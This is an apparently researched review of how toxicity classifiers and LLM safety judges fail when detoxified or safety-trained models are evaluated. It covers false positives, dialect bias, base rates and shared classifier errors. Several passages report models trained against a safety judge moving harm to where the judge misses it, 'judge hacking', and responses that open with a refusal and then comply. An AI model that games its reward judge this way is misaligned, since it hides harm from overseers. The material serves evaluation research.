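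Another problem is restriction of range. A correlation shrinks when it is calculated over a narrow range of scores, even if the relation between scores and ratings is the same everywhere. (Height and weight correlate less among people who are all between 175 and 180 centimetres tall than among adults in general.) For a straight-line relation with even scatter, a correlation r over the whole range becomes

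$$r_{\text{band}}=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

within a band, where u is the standard deviation of the scores in the band divided by their standard deviation over the whole range. If scores are spread evenly within each of the study's four bands, u is about 0.27. The standard model's overall correlation of 0.49 then becomes about 0.15 within a single band. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it suggests that 0.13 is an ordinary value for a band this narrow and that the standard model's 0.65 is the unusual one.

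The other figures support this reading. For non-toxic prompts, the standard model's top-band correlation was already −0.11, and filtering lowered it to −0.33. For toxic prompts in the lowest band, filtering raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.59. With so few texts per cell, the correlations show no clear pattern.

Restriction of range may also have lowered some of the overall correlations. A toxic prompt can put a detoxified model's text in a high sampling band even when the continuation itself scores low. The continuation scores would then cover a narrower range than the standard model's.

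The false-positive result doesn't depend on these correlations. A classifier could rank the texts in the top band at random and still be right that most of them are toxic. The share of top-scored texts that people call toxic is therefore more useful for an audit than a correlation within the band.

### Texts that mention gay people and Muslims

The team read the false positives and found that many mentioned an identity group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the standard model's continuations and in 4.1% of those flagged with a score above 0.5. After the training data was filtered at 0.05, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

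The share of flagged texts containing "gay" could have risen from 4.1% to 30% even if the filtered model didn't write about gay people more often. This would happen if the filter eliminated nine tenths of the other flagged texts and left the ones containing "gay" as they were.

Not all of these texts are false positives. One author read 50 randomly chosen continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Between 32% and 66% were therefore harmless, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. The sample was small and had only one rater, and the threshold was 0.5 rather than the 0.75 used in the main false-positive analysis.

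One printed example, which recommends a capital city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break", scored 0.80. A text about a proud parent of a gay son scored 0.52. Because of such errors, developers who used the same scores to choose training data or block outputs would remove friendly and neutral texts about gay people along with the abuse.

### African-American English

Toxicity classifiers are also known to give higher scores to African-American English. Welbl and colleagues compared tweets in this dialect with tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for English associated with white Americans. Perspective API scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets.

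They then used tweets from both groups as prompts and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect:

| Model | Measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Probability of toxicity (classifier) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Standard | Average human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | Probability of toxicity (classifier) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
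| Training data filtered at 0.05 | Average human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The classifier's figures differ between the dialects, but the human ratings are nearly the same. Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation. They may well be right, but the human test was too small to confirm this.

If every continuation had the same chance of a high score, the classifier's 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to high scores for about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The human averages for the standard model have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, so the true gap between the dialects could be from about −8 to +10 points. Even if raters agreed with the classifier about the gap, a sample of this size would probably not have shown it.

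#### What detoxification did to the modelling of dialects

A model can also get lower toxicity scores by becoming worse at the language of the groups that a classifier over-flags. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this with GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 62 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely tokens. All the tweets in this comparison were non-toxic:

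| Tweets | GPT-2 | Further training on non-toxic text | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| African-American English | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Mentions of minority identities | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

(GeDi steers a model's choice of words with a second, smaller language model.)

Detoxification did the most damage on tweets that mention minority identities. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 4.3 on these tweets, compared with 2.2 on African-American English and 2.1 on White-aligned English. GPT-2 was already about three times worse on African-American English than on White-aligned English before detoxification, but the gap became extreme only when the researchers increased GeDi's strength. At the highest setting, perplexity on African-American English was almost 400 times that on White-aligned English.

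Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labelled comments that all these methods rely on. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so the labels link both the dialect and the identity terms with toxicity.

They also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations with plain GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The workers found the detoxified outputs less toxic but usually lower in quality, especially for prompts in African-American English. For instance, they judged GeDi's continuations to be more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones. The study did not select outputs by toxicity score, so it cannot show whether the highest scores were correct.

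Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own model. Filtering the training data harmed its predictions of African-American English more than those of White-aligned English. It also created a gap in how well the model predicted texts about female and male actors, which the standard model had predicted equally well. Among the ethnic groups they compared, predictions worsened most for texts about Hispanic Americans, which the standard model had predicted best.

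### Later studies with human raters

Researchers still use human raters to evaluate detoxified models, but mostly to check whether a new method works on average. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced a steering method that favours words given high probability by a model trained on non-toxic comments and low probability by one trained on toxic comments. The probability of toxicity fell from 0.520 to 0.128. Crowdworkers then compared randomly chosen continuations of 120 random non-toxic prompts. They rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they rated it more toxic.

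The two results are compatible. Under the same simplification as before, the automatic figures correspond to a drop from about 2.9% to 0.5% in the share of single continuations with a high score. So in most of the random pairs, neither text would have had a high score, and the crowdworkers were comparing two more or less harmless texts. Welbl and colleagues objected that pairwise comparisons can give weight to minor differences between non-toxic texts.

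*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used a different sample to test InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The sample was 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly over the range of prompt toxicity. This produces more toxic outputs than usual but doesn't single out those with the highest scores. The main result was the same in Perspective API scores and human ratings. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when both models were told to be respectful, and about as toxic without that instruction.

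*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) used random sampling, with 150 prompts and three of the 25 continuations from each method. Human raters preferred the new method to one of its rivals on every measure. They also rated it more fluent than another rival that had a better automatic fluency score.

In *CausalDetox* (April 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues steered a newer model, LLaMA-3-8B, by changing the activity of the components they had identified as most responsible for toxic text. Two raters, who did not know which method had produced which text, scored 60 randomly sampled generations. Their average toxicity rating fell 23%, from 0.240 to 0.184. The average score from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, fell about 26% across the same three datasets. The drops are similar, but the human one amounts to a difference of about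 three texts, even if the raters read 60 from each version.

The 2026 replication of DExperts, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used no human ratings and lists its reliance on Perspective API as a limitation. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of GPT-2's continuations that scored 0.5 or more fell from 4.2% to zero, which left no flagged outputs to rate. On ToxiGen, a collection of prompts meant to elicit veiled hate speech, 1.5% of the outputs still scored 0.5 or more. The researchers describe patterns in these failures, such as stereotypes presented as facts, but do not count how many were false positives. As a worst case, they also plotted the classifier scores, without human ratings, of the highest-scoring 10% of outputs.

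Many recent human evaluations concern a different task, in which a system rewrites a toxic sentence politely. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) uses human scores for 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems in nine languages. In *AraDetox* (2026), three Arabic speakers rated every rewrite in the evaluation sample and judged that the systems had removed the offence in 87% to 93% of cases, consistent with the automatic results. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes human judgement as the final standard for such systems and a way to validate automatic metrics. Because these studies start from a fixed set of toxic sentences, they cannot show which of a detoxified model's own outputs get high scores or whether those scores are right.

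None of these later evaluations repeated the audit of top-scored outputs. Where they compared human and automatic toxicity results, the two generally agreed in direction. This matches the DeepMind result for averages but doesn't test the one for high scores. The evidence that most high scores are false positives after strong detoxification therefore still comes mainly from one small model and one classifier from 2021. Auditors could run the same test on a current model, but they would need another classifier because Perspective API is closing.

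## Why do high scores become less reliable after detoxification?

Perspective API scored the standard model and its detoxified versions in the same way, but raters agreed with most of its high scores for the standard model and with few of them after strong detoxification. Precision can fall like this because detoxification succeeded. When a model writes less toxic text, false positives make up a larger share of the high scores, even if the classifier works as well as before. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that detoxification fitted the models to the classifier's mistakes.

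### Fewer toxic texts to find

Let θ be the base rate, r the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Correct flags make up rθ of all outputs and false positives make up f(1 − θ). By Bayes' rule, precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\theta}{r\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta)}$$

Suppose the classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of outputs are toxic, correct flags make up 4% of all outputs and false positives 0.95%, so precision is 4/4.95, or 81%. If only 0.1% are toxic, correct flags make up 0.08% and false positives almost 1%, so precision is only 7%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, would be the same in both cases because the classifier hasn't changed. A good benchmark result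 therefore can't be used to predict the drop in precision.

The calculation assumes that r and f stay constant. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) contrasts this with the assumption that a given score always means the same probability of toxicity. The DeepMind ratings contradict the second assumption for high scores.

Wu and Resnick also estimated base rates in the kind of text that Perspective API was built for. After calibrating its scores with crowdworkers' labels, they estimated that 7.75% of comments on news topics were toxic on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 12.93% on YouTube. At these rates the invented classifier would have a precision of 87% to 92%. Moderators could therefore rely on its flags, even though most of the outputs it flagged in an audit of a detoxified model would be false positives.

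A lower base rate cannot fully explain the DeepMind result, though, because f must have fallen as well. If every continuation has the same chance of a high score, the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts implies that the API flagged about 2.3% of the standard model's continuations, but only 0.04% after the strictest data filter and the output filter. Raters disagreed with perhaps 15% of the standard model's highest scores. If the same share of all its flags were wrong, false positives would make up about 0.34% of its continuations, more than eight times the filtered model's total flag rate. These figures are rough, but they indicate that the filters removed many harmless texts with high scores. Precision fell because the filters removed an even larger share of the toxic ones.

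### Toxic texts that the classifier misses

Now suppose that detoxification has changed the kind of toxic text a model writes. Toxic texts make up 0.5% of its outputs, but most are veiled threats or polite contempt, and the classifier flags only 16% of them. It still flags 1% of harmless texts. For 100,000 outputs, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Rare toxicity, mostly flagged | More toxicity, mostly missed |
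|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 100 | 500 |
| Toxic outputs flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 999 | 995 |
| All flagged outputs | 1,079 | 1,075 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Toxic outputs missed | 20 | 420 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of outputs in both cases, and auditors who rated every flagged output would get practically the same result, even though the second model writes five times as much toxic text. Low precision among flagged outputs is therefore not enough to show that a model has overfitted to the score. Auditors can distinguish the two cases only by rating unflagged outputs.

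Auditors would need to rate many unflagged texts. A random sample of 1,000 would contain at least two toxic texts about 2% of the time in the first case and 93% of the time in the second. With only 105 texts, the number Welbl and colleagues took from the lowest score band, auditors would have a 64% chance of finding nothing toxic even in the second case.

The DeepMind study provides some indirect evidence. Training on the most strictly filtered data raised the model's prediction error by 34% on web documents that Perspective API scored 0.5 or more, but by only 7% on those that scored below 0.1. So the model did get worse at predicting the kind of text that the API scores as toxic. Welbl and colleagues did not make this comparison for toxic text that the API misses. The average human rating across all score bands also fell, which is evidence against widespread evasion, although the sample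 from the lowest band was small.

### Selection on a noisy score

Regression to the mean produces a similar effect without any threshold. When people pick out the most extreme values of a noisy measurement, the true values are usually less extreme, because part of what made the measurements stand out was error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this. Suppose that a score S is the true harm H plus an independent error Z with an average of zero, and that both follow normal distributions. Then the expected harm of a text with score s is

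$$E[H\mid S=s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where μ is the average harm. If harm has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, the fraction is 0.8, and a text that scores 3 points above average is on average 2.4 points more harmful than average. If detoxification reduces the variance of harm to 0.25, the fraction drops to 0.2, and the same 3 points correspond to only 0.6 points of harm. The error has the same size as before, but there are fewer real differences left for the score to measure. (Perspective API's scores run from 0 to 1 and are not normally distributed, so this illustrates the mechanism and does not fit the data.)

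An output filter that returns the lowest-scoring of four texts has the opposite problem, because that text will on average be more toxic than its score suggests. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the best estimate tends to be worse than its estimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, connects the curse with regression to the mean. This effect is another reason not to evaluate a model with the score that filtered its outputs.

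With normally distributed errors, a higher score still means more harm on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this depends on how common very large errors are. It proves that selecting ever higher scores leads to ever higher true values if large errors become rare quickly enough and the true value has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with a few enormous ones, the highest scores can be mostly mistakes, such as a very high score for a friendly sentence because it contains the word "gay".

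### Online comments and machine text

Perspective API was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. Welbl and colleagues warn that language model outputs fall outside both its training domain and its intended use. One of their false positives, the paragraph about salmon production, lists Latin species names under the heading of popular small fish, which few people would write in a comment section. Perspective API may well score such odd text unpredictably.

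This problem probably accounts for some of the individual errors, but it does not explain why precision fell. The standard model's outputs were also machine text, and raters mostly agreed with the high scores the classifier gave them. The classifier also flagged very few of the strongly filtered model's outputs, so such errors can have affected only a tiny share of them. Auditors could test for a domain effect by comparing f, the share of harmless texts flagged, between comments and model outputs. A change in the base rate alone would not change f.

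Unfamiliar text can also lead a classifier to miss harm. According to *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), classifiers trained on human writing often misjudge toxic text written by language models. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) adapted the inputs of several toxicity benchmarks to specialist fields such as finance, and safety classifiers then generally reported less harm. The drop was strongest and most consistent on RealToxicityPrompts. The paper concludes that specialist vocabulary easily causes the classifiers to miss harm. Alternatively, the models may have responded less harmfully to the adapted inputs. Human ratings could settle which explanation is right.

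### Scorers that share errors

Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective API as their data filter because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. The BERT classifier in their output filter was trained on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity labels, and the classifier inside PPLM was trained on data from a toxic comment competition. All three scorers were therefore trained on labelled online comments and probably share some mistakes.

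The effect of shared mistakes on an audit depends on their direction. Suppose a model writes 100,000 texts, 5,000 of them toxic, and the evaluator flags 4,000 of the toxic texts and 950 harmless ones. An output filter then removes 98% of the toxic texts and 5% of the harmless ones.

- If the filter's errors are independent of the evaluator's, about 80 toxic and 900 harmless texts with flags remain. Precision drops from 81% to 8%, and the outputs contain 100 toxic texts in total.
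- If the filter shares the evaluator's false positives and removes 90% of them, only 95 harmless texts with flags remain, and precision is 46%.
- If the filter shares the evaluator's misses and lets all 1,000 of them through, the flagged texts are the same as in the independent case, with a precision of 8%. But the outputs now contain 1,080 toxic texts instead of 100.

Shared false positives thus make the remaining high scores look more reliable, while shared misses leave harm undetected without affecting precision. If the filter is fairly independent, low precision is expected, because the texts that still score high are those on which the two classifiers disagreed. This probably explains part of the DeepMind result. Texts that passed the BERT filter's threshold of 0.01 but scored above 0.75 on Perspective API were almost certainly harmless according to BERT, and the raters mostly agreed.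 If the team had filtered the outputs with Perspective API itself, toxic and harmless texts with the same score would have been equally likely to pass, so a score of 0.9 would have been about as reliable as before.

Current safety classifiers miss many of the same harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people labelled harmful, Jev rated 30 safe with at least 93% confidence. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, confidently missed 15 of those 30, while about three would be expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent. WildGuard, another open classifier, missed 16.

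A scorer can be more accurate without being more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors coincide more often when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao (2026) found that language models used as judges are mostly wrong on the same cases as Jev, although they cost 16 to 357 times as much. Adding judges helps less than one might hope, since the ten that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the reference judge belongs to the same model family as the training judges, so part of the measured gains could reflect the family's preferences rather than people's, as the paper acknowledges.

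### Training a model against a score

Filters choose among texts that a model would have written anyway, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it has more opportunity to drift towards harm that the classifier misses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the score makes the true result worse. The DeepMind models show no sign of overoptimisation by this definition, because their average toxicity as rated by humans mostly fell along with the scores.

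Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation with reward models, which score answers by predicting what people prefer. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. When the system wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score followed

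$$R=\alpha\sqrt{K}-\beta K,\qquad K=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

K measures how far selection moves the outputs from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at √K = α/(2β). Random error alone would not produce a peak, because under the regression formula the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from reward models' errors on answers unlike their training data. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

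Their experiments went up to n = 60,000, or a K of about 10. An output filter that chooses among at most four texts has a K of no more than 0.64. Such a small K is another reason to doubt that DeepMind's output filter overfitted its outputs to a score, although the values of α and β for toxicity classifiers are unknown.

Since the gold standard was itself a model, these curves don't show when people would notice a decline. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) estimates a curve of the same form, A√K + BK, from several human ratings per text. A depends on how closely the score follows human ratings overall, and B corrects for what happens as selection concentrates on high scores. Two scores can have the same correlation with human ratings but a different B, so an average correlation can't predict the effect of optimising.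 The method predicted human ratings of summaries, translations and stories better than A alone, but the researchers tested it only up to K = 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two texts.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a score needs to be accurate among the best-scoring answers, because optimisation moves the model towards them. For a model trained to be harmless, these are the outputs with the lowest harm scores. Auditors who review the outputs with the highest harm scores are therefore looking for signs of overoptimisation at the wrong end of the scale.

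#### Missed harm during training

Lee and colleagues looked at the right end. They trained two small chat models with Jev's probability of harmlessness as the reward for answers to harmful requests. A separate judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the responses, and the team tracked those that Qwen3Guard called harmful and Jev confidently passed. In some runs they replaced the probability with a yes-or-no verdict from the same judge. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, comparing the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299:

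| Reward | Harmful responses | Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

When the probability was the reward, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs. Its share of all harm rose in most of them, to varying degrees, because training removed the visible harm faster. When the yes-or-no verdict was the reward, the amount of missed harm rose. In the second run, it almost doubled while total harm fell by more than a third. This is the second case in the earlier table, in which the model's harm moves to where the classifier doesn't detect it. An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because the success rate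 of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16%.

The measured change in missed harm can depend on the judge. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard for the reward, missed harm stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard, but rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs according to another judge, gpt-oss-120b. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise began with a refusal but then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

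Two people then rated 200 responses from the end of two probability-reward runs. Of the 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful", so Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, greatly overstated the missed harm. A likely reason is that harm is rare among responses one judge has already passed, so most of a second judge's flags there will be wrong. The raters often disagreed. They also rated no early responses and none from the yes-or-no runs, so the evidence that missed harm rose comes only from automatic judges.

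Measuring with the training judge would be worse. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a verifier decided which of a cheap model's answers to accept. The error rate measured through the verifier stayed at 3% while the true error rate reached 32%. Better judges do help: in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models exploited accurate judges less deeply. The correlation between judge accuracy and depth of exploitation was −0.69 over 12 pairs of judge and model, though the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14.

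A model also learns some of a judge's errors more readily than others. Yue and Vance (*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, 2026) used 814 training runs to teach small models to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised that answer for that one question. But when a judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss. A toxicity classifier that over-flags mentions of gay people or Muslims makes the same kind of category-wide error, so auditors would need to compare results by topic to find its effects.

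## Do human reviewers agree with the language models now used as judges?

Safety evaluations now mostly use a language model as the judge instead of Perspective API. In some studies LLM judges agreed with people almost perfectly, but in one large study they did little better than chance. Much of this difference comes from how researchers chose the texts that people checked, though the task and the choice of judge also matter.

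### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Even while the service ran, researchers could never choose to keep using the same version of its model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a change log, and announced updates only in a group, which it said could not cover every update.

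In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues reported that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts roughly halved the number of toxic prompts and changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. A newer model could therefore look safer than an older one just because its outputs were scored later. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore the older outputs to check.

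Perspective API was also a poor fit for chatbots. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so it missed harmful text after a long polite opening. An LLM judge can assess the whole answer together with the request, and developers can give it a written policy that covers harms other than rudeness.

Model versions remain a problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind OpenAI's moderation service may change while its "latest" name stays the same. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of an open model such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, but whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harm, and researchers rarely track prompt versions. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but they recommend using these scores only for comparisons with older work. For new evaluations, they advise using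 human labels where possible.

### Agreement beyond chance

Studies of LLM judges usually report agreement, the share of texts that the judge and a person label in the same way. When nearly all texts deserve the same label, even a useless judge has high agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the person use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

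*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) contains an extreme case. A judge and the paper's authors agreed in 102 of 105 cases (97%) on whether a response contained a faithful description. But the judge had labeled all 105 faithful, missing the three inaccuracies the authors found. Because it used only one label, its kappa is 0.

Kappa can understate agreement. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters gave the same coherence judgment for 85% of texts, but their kappa was only 0.24 because almost all of the texts were coherent. When harm is rare, it's best to report precision and recall alongside kappa.

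### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, compared LLM judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench to four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated searches for inputs that get past a model's refusals.

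A judge called StrongREJECT scored every answer from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the answers that scored above 0.5. They used a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a label of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model tried to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside labellers for the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

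They then tested four further judges on 2,746 of these answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and method. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-3-27B's.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much. When JailJudge scored answers from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the method. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

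The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of the answers StrongREJECT flagged were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, which are 22% and 78% of the total, but it lists the percentages the other way round. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls from level 1 to level 5. In that case StrongREJECT's precision was 22%, meaning that about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmless. If the percentages are correct instead, its precision was 78%. The error doesn't affect the other judges' near-chance accuracy, because the researchers balanced the subset used to measure it.

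#### How the sample lowers accuracy

The researchers say they did not label the answers StrongREJECT had rated harmless because most were obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. Labelling only the flagged answers is a sensible way to measure precision, but it leaves out the answers that are easiest to judge. StrongREJECT wrongly flagged all the harmless answers that remain, and other judges are likely to get them wrong too.

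An invented example shows how large the effect can be. One judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers, people label all 1,000, and the researchers test a second judge:

| | Flagged by the first judge | Not flagged | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Harmful according to people | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Harmful and flagged by the second judge | 35 | 2 | 37 |
| Harmless but flagged by the second judge | 30 | 10 | 40 |
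| Accuracy of the second judge | 55% | 98% | 94% |
| Kappa of the second judge | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The second judge seems to do about as well as chance in the first column and quite well in the last. The result of *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore applies to answers that another judge has already flagged, and the same judges would probably be much more accurate on ordinary traffic.

But an audit of the highest-risk outputs falls in the first column. If the study's results hold for their model, auditors can't rely on a second judge to identify which flagged outputs are harmful. Similarly, people rated most of the top-scored outputs of strongly detoxified models as harmless, although that finding involved different models, a different classifier and a different type of harm.

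Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. A judge that checks for usable instructions would rate an answer with broken code as harmless, while the study's labellers would call it harmful.

### Studies with high agreement

HarmBench's judge did much better on a different sample. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared it with majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers from the set used to validate HarmBench's classifier. The judge had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. If half of the answers were harmful, its accuracy was about 89%. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the worst of them missed 94% of the harmful answers.

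Llama-Guard-3, one of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, also has a much better result elsewhere. The team behind *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* used it to decide whether models had complied with harmful requests, and compared its verdicts with a human consensus. Other studies have tested judges on different questions:

- In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded how completely four frontier models recalled facts, and three graduate students graded the same answers.
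- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled whether 90 responses broke a particular rule, with two people for each response.
- In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts decided whether a counsellor's replies, written by a language model, were harmful.

| Study | Question for the judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Did the model comply? | 94.8% | 0.90 |
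| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Did the model recall the facts? | 90.1% to 93.4% | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does the response break this rule? | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Is the reply harmful? | 77.9% to 86.8% | 0.33 to 0.39 |

The judges did about as well as people in two of these studies. In *EUDAIMONIA*, two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, only slightly above the judge's 0.71. Llama-Guard-3's kappa of 0.90 is higher than the 0.80 between the human raters, but the researchers had its verdicts for only 97 answers and compared them with the raters' consensus, which contains fewer individual mistakes than one person's labels. The higher kappa therefore doesn't mean that Llama-Guard-3 judged the answers better than the raters did.

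The counselling judge found between 91.5% and 95.2% of the replies that the experts called harmful, but its kappa was low. This can happen when one label dominates the sample.

#### The question matters

LLM judges tend to agree with people on questions where people agree with each other. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators rated chatbot responses on four criteria. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 on whether the response was a refusal and 0.89 on whether it referred the user to outside help or other resources. It was only 0.20 on how well the response was grounded in psychology, rated from 1 to 5, and 0.29 on relevance. The LLM judges agreed well with the annotators on the two yes-or-no criteria and less well on the other two.

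Part of this is due to the measure, because kappa penalizes a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5. But the judge also gave higher scores, rating psychological grounding an average of 0.56 points above one annotator and 0.94 points above the other. The researchers suspect that the annotators compared the responses with psychological theory in general, while the judge assessed only whether they were reasonable given what the user had written.

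Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar divide when they compared six judges with each other. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters. When the judges decided whether responses to requests about violence and similar harms were safe, alpha was between 0.42 and 0.61 across six languages. For advice in regulated fields such as finance and for automated decisions about people, it was slightly below zero in every language, even though the judges gave the same label 74% to 79% of the time. (The French and Farsi results for this second group are identical in every digit, which looks like a copying error.)

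The raw agreement was high because most judges called most of the advice safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, reasoning that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. This disagreement is about policy, so a clearer written policy might settle it. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was closer to people's views. All six judges were small or older models by the standards of late 2026.

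#### Do better models make better judges?

The choice of model matters, but a larger or newer model isn't always a better judge of harm. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human raters in *EUDAIMONIA* only 81.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026), Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, agreed with people on 89% of 898 conversations between programmers. It labelled all 696 non-toxic conversations correctly but missed 101 of the 202 toxic ones, a failure that the overall agreement rate obscures.

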